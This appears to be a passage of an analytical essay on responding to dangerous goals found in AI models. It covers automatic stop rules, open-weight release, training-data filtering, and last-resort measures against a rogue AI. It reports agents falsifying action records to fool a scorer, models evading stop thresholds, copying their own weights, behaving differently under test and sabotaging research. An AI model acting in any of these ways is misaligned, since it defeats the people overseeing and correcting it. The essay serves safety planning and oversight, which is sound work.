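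China's version failed within a week. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. China's securities regulator suspended the rule that evening and blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who feared being trapped by a halt rushed to sell first and so pushed the index towards the limit. The two limits were also so close together that a short pause could easily turn into a full closure.

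An AI model that knew what would trigger a stop might also stay just below the threshold, or hurry to finish before anyone intervened. The ExploitGym agents tried something similar after reading a paper about the test. They wrongly concluded that the scorer would check the records of their actions, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. METR found falsified outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all of them appeared to be small trials. The designers of an automatic stop should therefore expect a capable model to guess the rule and try to defeat it.

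A market halt is also easier to trigger fairly than an AI shutdown because it depends on an index that everyone can see. An alarm about a model depends on an interpretation of the model's intentions that may be wrong, so a short pause is a safer automatic response than a permanent shutdown. The imaginary company could pause its model for a few minutes while the hospitals switched to their fallback, and end the session only if a second check confirmed the alarm.

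The company could also give itself more time by slowing the harm down. Suppose its model's weights take up one terabyte and the model can send data out at 10 gigabits a second. The model could copy its weights to an outside computer in about 13 minutes, well within the hour that OpenAI's targets allow staff. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, the same copy would take about 22 hours. Staff could then investigate the alarm and cut the connection before the transfer finished. After that, stopping the original model would not stop the copy.

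## When copies of the weights are outside the developer's control

Suppose the interpretability team also finds the self-copying goal in the smaller model the imaginary company has published. Nothing the company does to its own copies will change the ones thousands of strangers have downloaded, and the company doesn't know who most of those people are.

### Why publication cannot be undone

Copying weights costs almost nothing. The one-terabyte file from the earlier example would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a copy works as well as the original. The copy needs no connection to the developer, so it would keep working even if the developer went out of business.

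Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and generating an answer takes about two per weight for each token of the answer. The number of weights cancels out:

computation for training ÷ computation for one answer ≈ 3 × training tokens ÷ answer tokens

If a developer trained a model on 550 billion tokens, someone with a copy could generate about 1.65 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each before using as much computation as the training did. People who could not have paid for the training can therefore afford to run the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese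 company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model.

A corrected version of an open-weight model only reaches the people who download it. Some will switch, but others will never hear of it, or will keep the old version because they have built products on it. Many will be running a modified version under a different name. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by Hugging Face, reports more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

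How much a correction helps depends on whether the harm adds up across copies. If each copy does a little damage, persuading 90% of holders to switch to the corrected version might prevent about 90% of the damage. But if a single copy could cause the whole loss, nearly everyone has to switch. Suppose 1,000 people hold the model and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it. The chance that they all delete it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

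### Release, theft and self-copying

Deliberate release is by far the most common of the three ways weights can leave a developer's control. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) has a timeline of important open-weight models from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026. All four entries for 2026 come from Chinese developers, so an American or European order to stop publishing would not have applied to them directly.

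People with authorised access have also leaked weights. Meta at first gave LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted it for anyone to download. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of its models. No leading developer appears to have confirmed that hackers stole the weights of its best model. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because thieves would keep quiet and the developer might not notice.

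Theft of a model, unlike publication, may put only one copy outside the developer's control, but whoever has it is probably hostile and will ignore any warning from the developer. Theft also differs from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, but it copies no weights, so researchers who found a goal in the original would still have to check whether the imitation has it.

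The third possibility is that a model copies itself. Researchers have had open-weight models make working copies of themselves in controlled tests, but nobody appears to have confirmed that a hosted model has moved its own weights out of its developer's control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted on another company's machines, but the models behind them still ran on OpenAI's computers, where staff could shut them down.

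### How capable open-weight models have become

A dangerous goal matters more in a model with the skills to pursue it, and the best open-weight models now trail the best hosted ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared their scores on 3 December and put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. 凤凰网 reports that Hugging Face's survey found a gap of two to five months. In May, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its capability index.

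*How far behind are open models?* analyses 17 benchmarks and reports that open models lag the frontier by roughly four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. Public scores may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

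Hacking ability is especially relevant if a model tries to copy itself. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind hosted models on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of a six- to seven-month gap for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

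These figures suggest how much time a developer gains by withholding a model because of its hacking skills, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. AISI observed those skills in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would have put an equally skilled open-weight model on the internet between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and open-weight developers might take longer to match it. The lag also measures only skill, and an open-weight model that catches up with a hosted one may have quite different goals.

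### Safeguards that users cannot easily remove

Someone running a downloaded copy can skip the monitoring, filters and bans that a developer applies to a hosted model. Before publishing the model, a developer can still train it to refuse dangerous requests, but further training usually reverses this easily.

Earlier safeguards trained a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge, but attackers could usually recover that knowledge within a few hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a more durable safeguard by removing the relevant text before training, so that the model would never learn from it.

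The researchers first searched the training data for terms connected with dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. The strictest filter discarded the rest, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage with a small classifier, and removed only about 5% of all documents in that stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. They then trained several models from scratch, with and without the filter, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

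The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless topics related to biological weapons. The original test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they lost no noticeable ability in other subjects.

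The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which a user might do with no bad intentions, quickly undid a competing safeguard but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

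This is strong evidence that filtering makes an attack more expensive, but a well-funded attacker could still easily afford one. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and running it longer would have been cheap. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues think that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing time, and might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. The text they used came from a larger collection of datasets and tests that had cost more than $200,000 to create. The filtered models could also use the missing information when someone included it in the prompt. A safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics helped with this, but no defense they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt. The models were also much weaker than today's best, and the researchers tested their factual knowledge, not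 their ability to carry out a plan.

### Why removing knowledge differs from removing a goal

Filtering works on knowledge because a specialised fact appears in relatively few documents. A tendency, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering out toxic and other harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suggest that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the retraining experiments, in which Nadaf found internal directions for recklessness in a model that had received no bad training.

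If self-copying grew out of the model's persistence with long jobs, the imaginary company might not have been able to prevent it by deleting documents about self-copying.

Filtering could still make such a goal less dangerous by removing some of the knowledge the model would need to achieve it. A model that had never learned to break into computers would find it harder to copy itself onto them. But an agent with a search tool could look up the missing information, much as the filtered models used information in their prompts.

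In one respect, a dangerous goal is easier to deal with than dangerous knowledge, because most people who download a model for work such as answering customers' questions would want the goal removed. Someone who wants help with a weapon, by contrast, will try to undo any safeguard against giving it. Users who want the goal removed can retrain their own copies, and the developer could publish the training examples they need. This helps only if they hear of the problem and have the skills to fix it, and a malicious user could keep the goal or strengthen it.

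### What a known goal is still good for

Once a model is public, the developer can no longer stop it but can still help others protect themselves. A useful warning would include both the model's goals and the conditions under which it misbehaves. If the imaginary company's model tries to copy itself only when it has network access and a long-running job, a hospital could keep using it for short tasks on an isolated computer. The company could also publish a test that lets people who distrust the internal evidence see the behaviour for themselves, including in modified versions of the model.

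Likely targets could prepare too. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, the paper recommends investing immediately in measures that leave an AI fewer ways to attack. Knowing the model's goal helps people choose where to start. If the goal is to obtain computing power, for example, companies that rent out servers could check new accounts more carefully and look for unexplained use of their machines.

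Hosting services have more control than any other outsider. A site such as Hugging Face could remove the weights, which would stop new downloads from that site but would not affect existing copies. Firms that run open-weight models for paying customers could switch to another model. This could matter a great deal for the largest models, which need more hardware than most people own. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that even Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. But Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less.

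Publishing the details can also help attackers. Software companies face this problem when they fix a security flaw, because the fix reveals where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Someone who read exactly what triggered a model's dangerous goal could likewise trigger that goal in other people's copies. The company might therefore tell hosting services and likely targets privately before it told the public. But with thousands of unknown holders, it would eventually have to announce the problem publicly.

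Using the earlier figures, suppose the published model would cause a loss of 200 if it is dangerous, and a warning would cost 5 and prevent a fifth of the loss. Warning people about a dangerous model then gains 0.2 × 200 − 5 = 35. A company that knew only that there was a 10% chance of danger would not issue the warning, because it would expect to prevent a loss of 4 at a cost of 5. Knowing the goal after publication is therefore worth 0.1 × 35 = 3.5, but the same finding before publication could have prevented the entire loss of 200.

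The company can also use the finding to change its next release. It can look for what in training produced the goal and check the new model for that goal before publishing. If the new version is also clearly better or cheaper to run, people who ignored the warning may switch anyway.

### Last-resort options

Warnings and fixes would not be enough against a highly capable AI that was spreading across unknown machines and threatening people everywhere. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do, on its own and at short notice, against such a system.

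| Option | Intended effect | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, which produce an electromagnetic pulse | Damage the electronics and power supplies that the AI needs | Unpredictable effects, enormous harm to people, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | Keep copies from spreading and coordinating | Too many alternative routes, and existing copies survive |
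| Specialised AI programs | Use up the AI's computing power, or find and delete its copies | Nobody knows whether they would work or stay under control |

A strong electromagnetic pulse from one nuclear explosion would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Many buildings would shield the computers inside them, and Vermeer thinks nobody could find out how well the method worked without trying it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The pulses would also wreck electricity grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI.

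Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. One approach is to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. This system depends on 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 organisations that operate them are headquartered in the United States. But many other computers store copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from every machine without using the internet to coordinate.

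Vermeer considers specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue AI more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. Authorities could give such a program whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. But the program might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too.

Knowing the AI's goal would help officials decide whether such extreme measures were justified, since Vermeer considers them only for a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. Officials would still not know where the copies were, but the goal might help them work out which model they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to identify who was behind the attack. A known goal could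 provide a clue, unless someone had altered the model.

Vermeer concludes that governments should put prevention first and agree on joint responses before a crisis. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, so it doesn't show that every escaped model would be unstoppable. Ordinary security work might be enough to stop a less capable model running on a few hundred known servers.

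### The dispute over open weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which is also one of its attractions. AISI notes that an open-weight model gives users a dependable base because no provider can change or withdraw it. A business that ran such a model on its own machines in June 2026 would not have lost it when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. This independence would protect a hospital from losing its model in a political dispute, but it would also prevent a developer from withdrawing a dangerous model.

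Kimi K3 made the disagreement public. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese model performed nearly as well as leading American ones, which prompted technology companies to defend open weights in a public letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, argues that open weights spread the benefits of AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Google and OpenAI, which keep the weights of their best models private.

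The letter's signatories accept that modified versions of a released model are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that closed models can also fail or be broken into, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They expect openness to improve safety because many independent researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later that the company had never advocated a ban. He agreed with many of the letter's points on access, competition and customers' control, but not with the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that in biology, an attacker might be able to create a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years to deploy. He proposed mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, including tests for alignment problems, and acknowledged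 that this would work only if China took part.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell products or computing power that benefit from open ones, so both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. The evidence on defence is mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked. Papadatos, a critic in the article, thinks people overstate this benefit, because a criminal group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government considered a ban and decided against it.

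The argument about independent scrutiny is particularly strong for goal-reading, because researchers can't examine or edit a model's internals without access to them. Karvonen, Huang, Nadaf and Basu all used open-weight models for this reason. Publishing weights therefore makes it more likely that somebody will discover a dangerous goal, but it also leaves everybody with fewer ways to act on the discovery. Developers could avoid part of this trade-off by giving outside researchers access before publication, as Anthropic gave METR access to private data, although the developer would then choose who gets access.

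A developer could also offer a model on its own servers for a while before publishing the weights. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, which left only ten days. With several months, the developer and outside auditors could watch the model in real use and search it for dangerous goals while the developer could still withdraw it. Customers who wanted their own copy would have to wait, and a rival might publish an equally capable model in the meantime.

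## Matching each finding to the response it needs

Keeping a model's weights private for a few more months gives auditors time to search it for dangerous goals. That time is wasted if nobody acts on what they find. Different findings need different responses, and each response stops working at some point. The table lists six things an interpretability team might learn about a model.

| Finding | Lever it needs | Last moment at which it helps | Worth without that lever |
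|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous goal is present | Withholding or retraining before release; withdrawal or shutdown afterwards | Before the model completes a serious harm or copies leave the developer's control | Likely targets can prepare |
| No dangerous goal is present | Withholding or shutdown that the developer is willing to end | While the model is on hold, or before someone stops it | Nothing for this decision, and people may become careless |
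| The goal appears only under a known condition | Retraining on that condition, with restrictions in the meantime | Before the condition arises in real use | Users can try to avoid the condition |
| The model behaves differently when it thinks it is in a test | Withholding until better evidence is available | Before anyone relies on the test results | A reason to watch the model more closely |
| The goal came from identifiable training data | Retraining | Before the next model's training begins, or while the developer still controls the current one | Other developers can check their own data |
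| Related models share the goal | Withholding or withdrawal of each related model | Before customers adopt it or strangers download it | A warning to whoever runs it |

### What each finding can change

A developer has the most options when the finding is that a model has a dangerous goal, because any of the four levers might help. The developer loses these options one by one as people adopt and copy the model.

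A reassuring finding is useful in fewer situations, mainly when the model would otherwise have stayed out of use. Suppose three companies each learn that their model has no dangerous goal. The first had already decided to release its model whatever the audit found, so the finding changes nothing. The second was holding its model back because it feared a dangerous goal, and can now release it. The third had shut its model down after an alarm, and can switch it back on. To a lesser extent, the finding also helps a company that would have retrained or restricted a safe model, by saving it the expense.

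The same reasoning applies to models that a company uses for its own research. Anthropic's alignment researchers write that if such models are misaligned, the company will at best face "enormous opportunity costs" because it can't trust its best tools. At worst, it will trust them and fail to notice that they are sabotaging its work. Well-founded reassurance would be very useful to a company that had kept its models away from safety research, because it could start using them there, but it wouldn't change what a company already using them does.

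Showing that a model is safe is also hard. Orgad and colleagues describe verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms as a largely unsolved problem, even for researchers who have its weights. In behavioural tests, UK AISI found no instances of three Claude models sabotaging research, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success.

Developers can weaken their own tests by using them too often. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger discusses a system card in which the developer ran the same tests on many versions of a model during training and used the results to guide that training. If a developer continues until the model passes the tests, the released version will pass them whether or not the model is aligned.

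When a goal appears only under a known condition, the developer can train the model on inputs that contain the condition. This removed the planted action in nearly all of Huang and colleagues' runs. *Operational Alignment* proposes a way to find such conditions before release. Auditors give the model pairs of cases that differ in one realistic detail of the setting but in nothing relevant to the rule being tested. If the model breaks the rule in only one case of a pair, the auditors know which detail mattered.

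Until the retraining is finished, the developer can try to prevent the condition from arising. This is easy if the condition is network access, but harder if it depends on who is using the model, as Anthropic found when it had to suspend Fable 5. Some narrow faults have a simpler remedy. Anthropic's June system card reports that the model behind Fable 5 had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that new instructions on claude.ai largely fixed this. A business that runs the model in its own product writes its own instructions, so it would need a separate fix.

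Learning that a model behaves differently under test mainly affects how much a developer should trust its other evidence about the model. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, points out that people often treat good behaviour in tests as evidence of underlying alignment without analysing that inference. A developer that was going to release the model because of its test results no longer has that reason and should wait for better evidence. If the finding comes after release, it can still justify closer monitoring, but customers will already have relied on the tests.

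*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a simplified version of this problem mathematically. Someone wants to use an AI agent that may be misaligned. They can't limit its actions or punish it, but they can run tests that resemble the real task and decide whether to deploy it based on the results. An agent that can't tell a test from the real task then has a reason to behave well in both, unless the person will deploy it whatever the results.

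Tracing a goal to particular training data is most useful before the next model starts training. OpenAI found the reward behind its models' habit of mentioning goblins too late to keep GPT-5.5 from picking it up. A developer that can't afford to retrain its current model can at least correct the data for the next one.

If a developer learns that related models share a goal, it may no longer be able to use one as a substitute. The imaginary company therefore needs to know whether its older model shares the goal before its hospitals switch to it. If another firm runs the related model, the company can only warn that firm.

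### One finding at four stages

Suppose the interpretability team proves that a model is working towards copying itself to outside computers. The later the team proves this, the fewer options the company has and the more people must agree to a response, even though the proof is just as strong.

If the model is still in training, the company can stop the run, correct the data or return to an earlier saved version. The head of research might be able to decide this alone, although the chief executive may have to accept a later launch. A company can also make the response routine. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) illustrates this with a system that blocks a model when its toxicity score exceeds a preset limit and restores the last version that passed its tests. A safety lead must approve the repair and the new results. If the model had a dangerous goal, the team would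 also have to examine the restored version. The company would have to stop staff from using the faulty one, because even an unreleased model can do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Suppose the team finds the goal a week after launch, when 200 customers are trying the model. The company can withdraw the model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and retrain it before relaunching. The head of the product and the chief executive must agree to the withdrawal. Customers need little more than notice, because they still have their old systems. Embarrassment may be the largest obstacle, since the people who approved the launch have to reverse it.

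A year later, several hospitals run their appointments on the model. The company can cut the model's network access immediately, but to withdraw it, the hospitals must now move to a substitute. The board will probably want a say because of the cost, and any cloud company that also runs the model has to stop its own copies. If the company refuses to act, a government or court may have to force it to. Everyone involved will also want stronger evidence than a year earlier.

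A model can be withdrawn quickly even if it has many users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company removed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had far more users than the imaginary company, but the update was only days old and the previous version was ready.

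Once the company has published the weights, it can offer a corrected version, warn people and ask hosting services to stop new downloads. But thousands of strangers would have to agree before the model could be stopped, whereas two people in one building could have stopped it at the start.

A model doesn't have to pass through all four stages. If its developer publishes the weights as soon as training ends, the model skips both stages at which withdrawal works.

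### Before the audit begins

A company should plan its response before an audit starts, while nobody knows which result will be inconvenient.

| Step | How it can go wrong | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the decision, the possible results and the action each would trigger | No result would change the plan, or an unclear result counts as a pass | Executives won't sign the action for the worst result |
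| Name the person with authority to act | They are unreachable, or a colleague can overrule them | They can't get a harmless test run paused |
| Secure a substitute | It shares the goal, or can't serve every customer | An audit of the substitute and a trial at full load |
| Measure the response time | Staff time only the technical work | A mock alarm, timed until the last copy stops |
| Rehearse | Everyone has prepared for the drill | A second drill, held at a weekend without notice |
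| Set a date for review | The model or its uses change first | A comparison of what the auditors examined with what is running now |

OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users shows why the planned action matters. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured flattery. The test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Managers had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone, and they launched it. OpenAI was also developing tests for deception, but it had used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It has since promised to block launches over such problems, even when the evidence is indirect or rests on testers' judgement.

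The plan also needs an entry for unclear results. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends keeping "undetermined" separate from "no issues" and recording every change to a threshold, so that an organisation can't adjust its criteria later to get a better result. If the imaginary company followed this advice, it would keep the model on hold when an audit ran out of time. Without such a rule, it might release the model because the launch date had arrived.

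Attaching a drastic action to a result can distort how people judge that result. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds could have forced the company to pause, which he expected to damage it badly with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked those capabilities, though he doesn't think the company actually made unreasonable judgements. An interpretability team would probably feel similar pressure if a single reading could cancel a launch.

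One remedy is to plan actions the company could realistically carry out. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making it harder to get help with chemical and biological weapons from Anthropic's models, a target that proved ambitious but achievable. The imaginary company might plan a two-week hold and a second audit after a first worrying result, and cancel only if the finding is confirmed.

Another remedy is to have other people check the conclusion. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes how Anthropic did this with a report of about 60 pages arguing that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low. A separate internal team with access to the same information checked the facts and wrote a critique. The team disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. An internal team still works for the company that wants to launch the model,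 so an outside evaluator should repeat the most important checks.

The person with authority to act also needs protection from last-minute changes to the plan. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic objects that a company has not committed to pausing if it "can simply change the commitment any time". The imaginary company's board could require 30 days' notice before any weakening of the plan took effect, so that executives could still weaken it, but not in the week of a launch.

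Staff who measure only the technical work will underestimate the response time. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old version of GPT-4o, but it finished removing the update about four days after it had finished releasing it. The delay was even longer if counted from the testers' warning. A mock alarm should therefore begin with an ambiguous report from an ordinary employee, because recognising the problem may take longer than fixing it.

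An audit needs a review date because it describes one version of a model in one setting. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that current benchmarks measure too little of how models behave in deployment. Auditors should record which tools the model had access to and how customers were using it. The company should bring the review forward if it later connects the hospitals' model to the internet.

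### Whether research should wait for levers

Requiring a response plan for every audit could imply that researchers should not study a model's goals until someone can act on what they find. One objection is that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues cite research on induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text. That research later influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model. The example supports the objection, although the benefit was to the model's design rather than its safety.

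Findings can also build political support. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a METR staff member argues that governments may become much more willing to act, and that METR could then help make their response better informed. A reader's reply to Redwood Research's essay on persuasive evidence makes a related case for studying models' internals now, so that researchers already have methods to apply once models misbehave in ways that everyone can recognise.

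Research may even create ways to act on its findings. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is much easier for regulators to require something AI developers already do than something nobody does. If several developers routinely audited their models for dangerous goals, a government could more easily require the audits and attach consequences to them. A law that required such audits before anyone knew how to do them would probably fail.

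Segerie (2023) gives the opposing case in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Segerie points out that people fully understand how atomic bombs work, and the bombs are still dangerous. Reading the mind of a psychopath such as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, would not make anyone safe either, because someone would first have to confine him. Interpretability tools have improved greatly since 2023, so some of Segerie's technical criticisms are out of date, but better tools don't weaken this argument. Segerie thinks that coordination between people is worth far more than interpretability, and that the best case for interpretability is that it draws people into the field and helps explain the problem to outsiders.

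Segerie also warns that interpretability can give people a false sense of control and help AI companies look responsible. How companies present their results can add to this. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the card disclosed some declines in safety with little emphasis, under a reassuring headline. The analysis found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the pattern common among leading developers.

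False reassurance can leave people worse off than no audit. Suppose again that 10% of models are dangerous, that each dangerous model causes a loss of 200, and that an audit catches 15% of them without false alarms. If developers release every model without an audit, the average loss is 20. Now suppose that hospitals give up their backup systems when they hear that a model has passed, which raises the loss from a dangerous model to 250. If developers ignore the alarms, then in every 1,000 models, 15 cause a loss of 200 and 85 cause a loss of 250, for an average of 24.25. If developers instead withhold every model that sets off the alarm, the average is still 21.25, and the audit would have to catch more than 20% of dangerous models to bring the average below 20.

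Karnofsky nevertheless sees a reason to publish some assessments that trigger nothing automatically. Anthropic's new Risk Reports only have to describe the current level of risk, and he expects the company to find honesty easier when its conclusions can't force it to pause. The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmaps are also public but "not hard commitments", and the company says it will openly grade its own progress toward them. This puts some pressure on the company, but much less than a rule that blocks a launch.

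The case for studying a model's goals without a way to act on the findings is strong when researchers want to learn something or warn somebody. It is much weaker when a company uses an audit to persuade customers that a model is safe, because customers may then give up their own safeguards. A company that publishes a reassuring result should therefore also publish what it would have done if the result had been bad. If it would have released the model anyway, customers such as hospitals would know to keep their backups.
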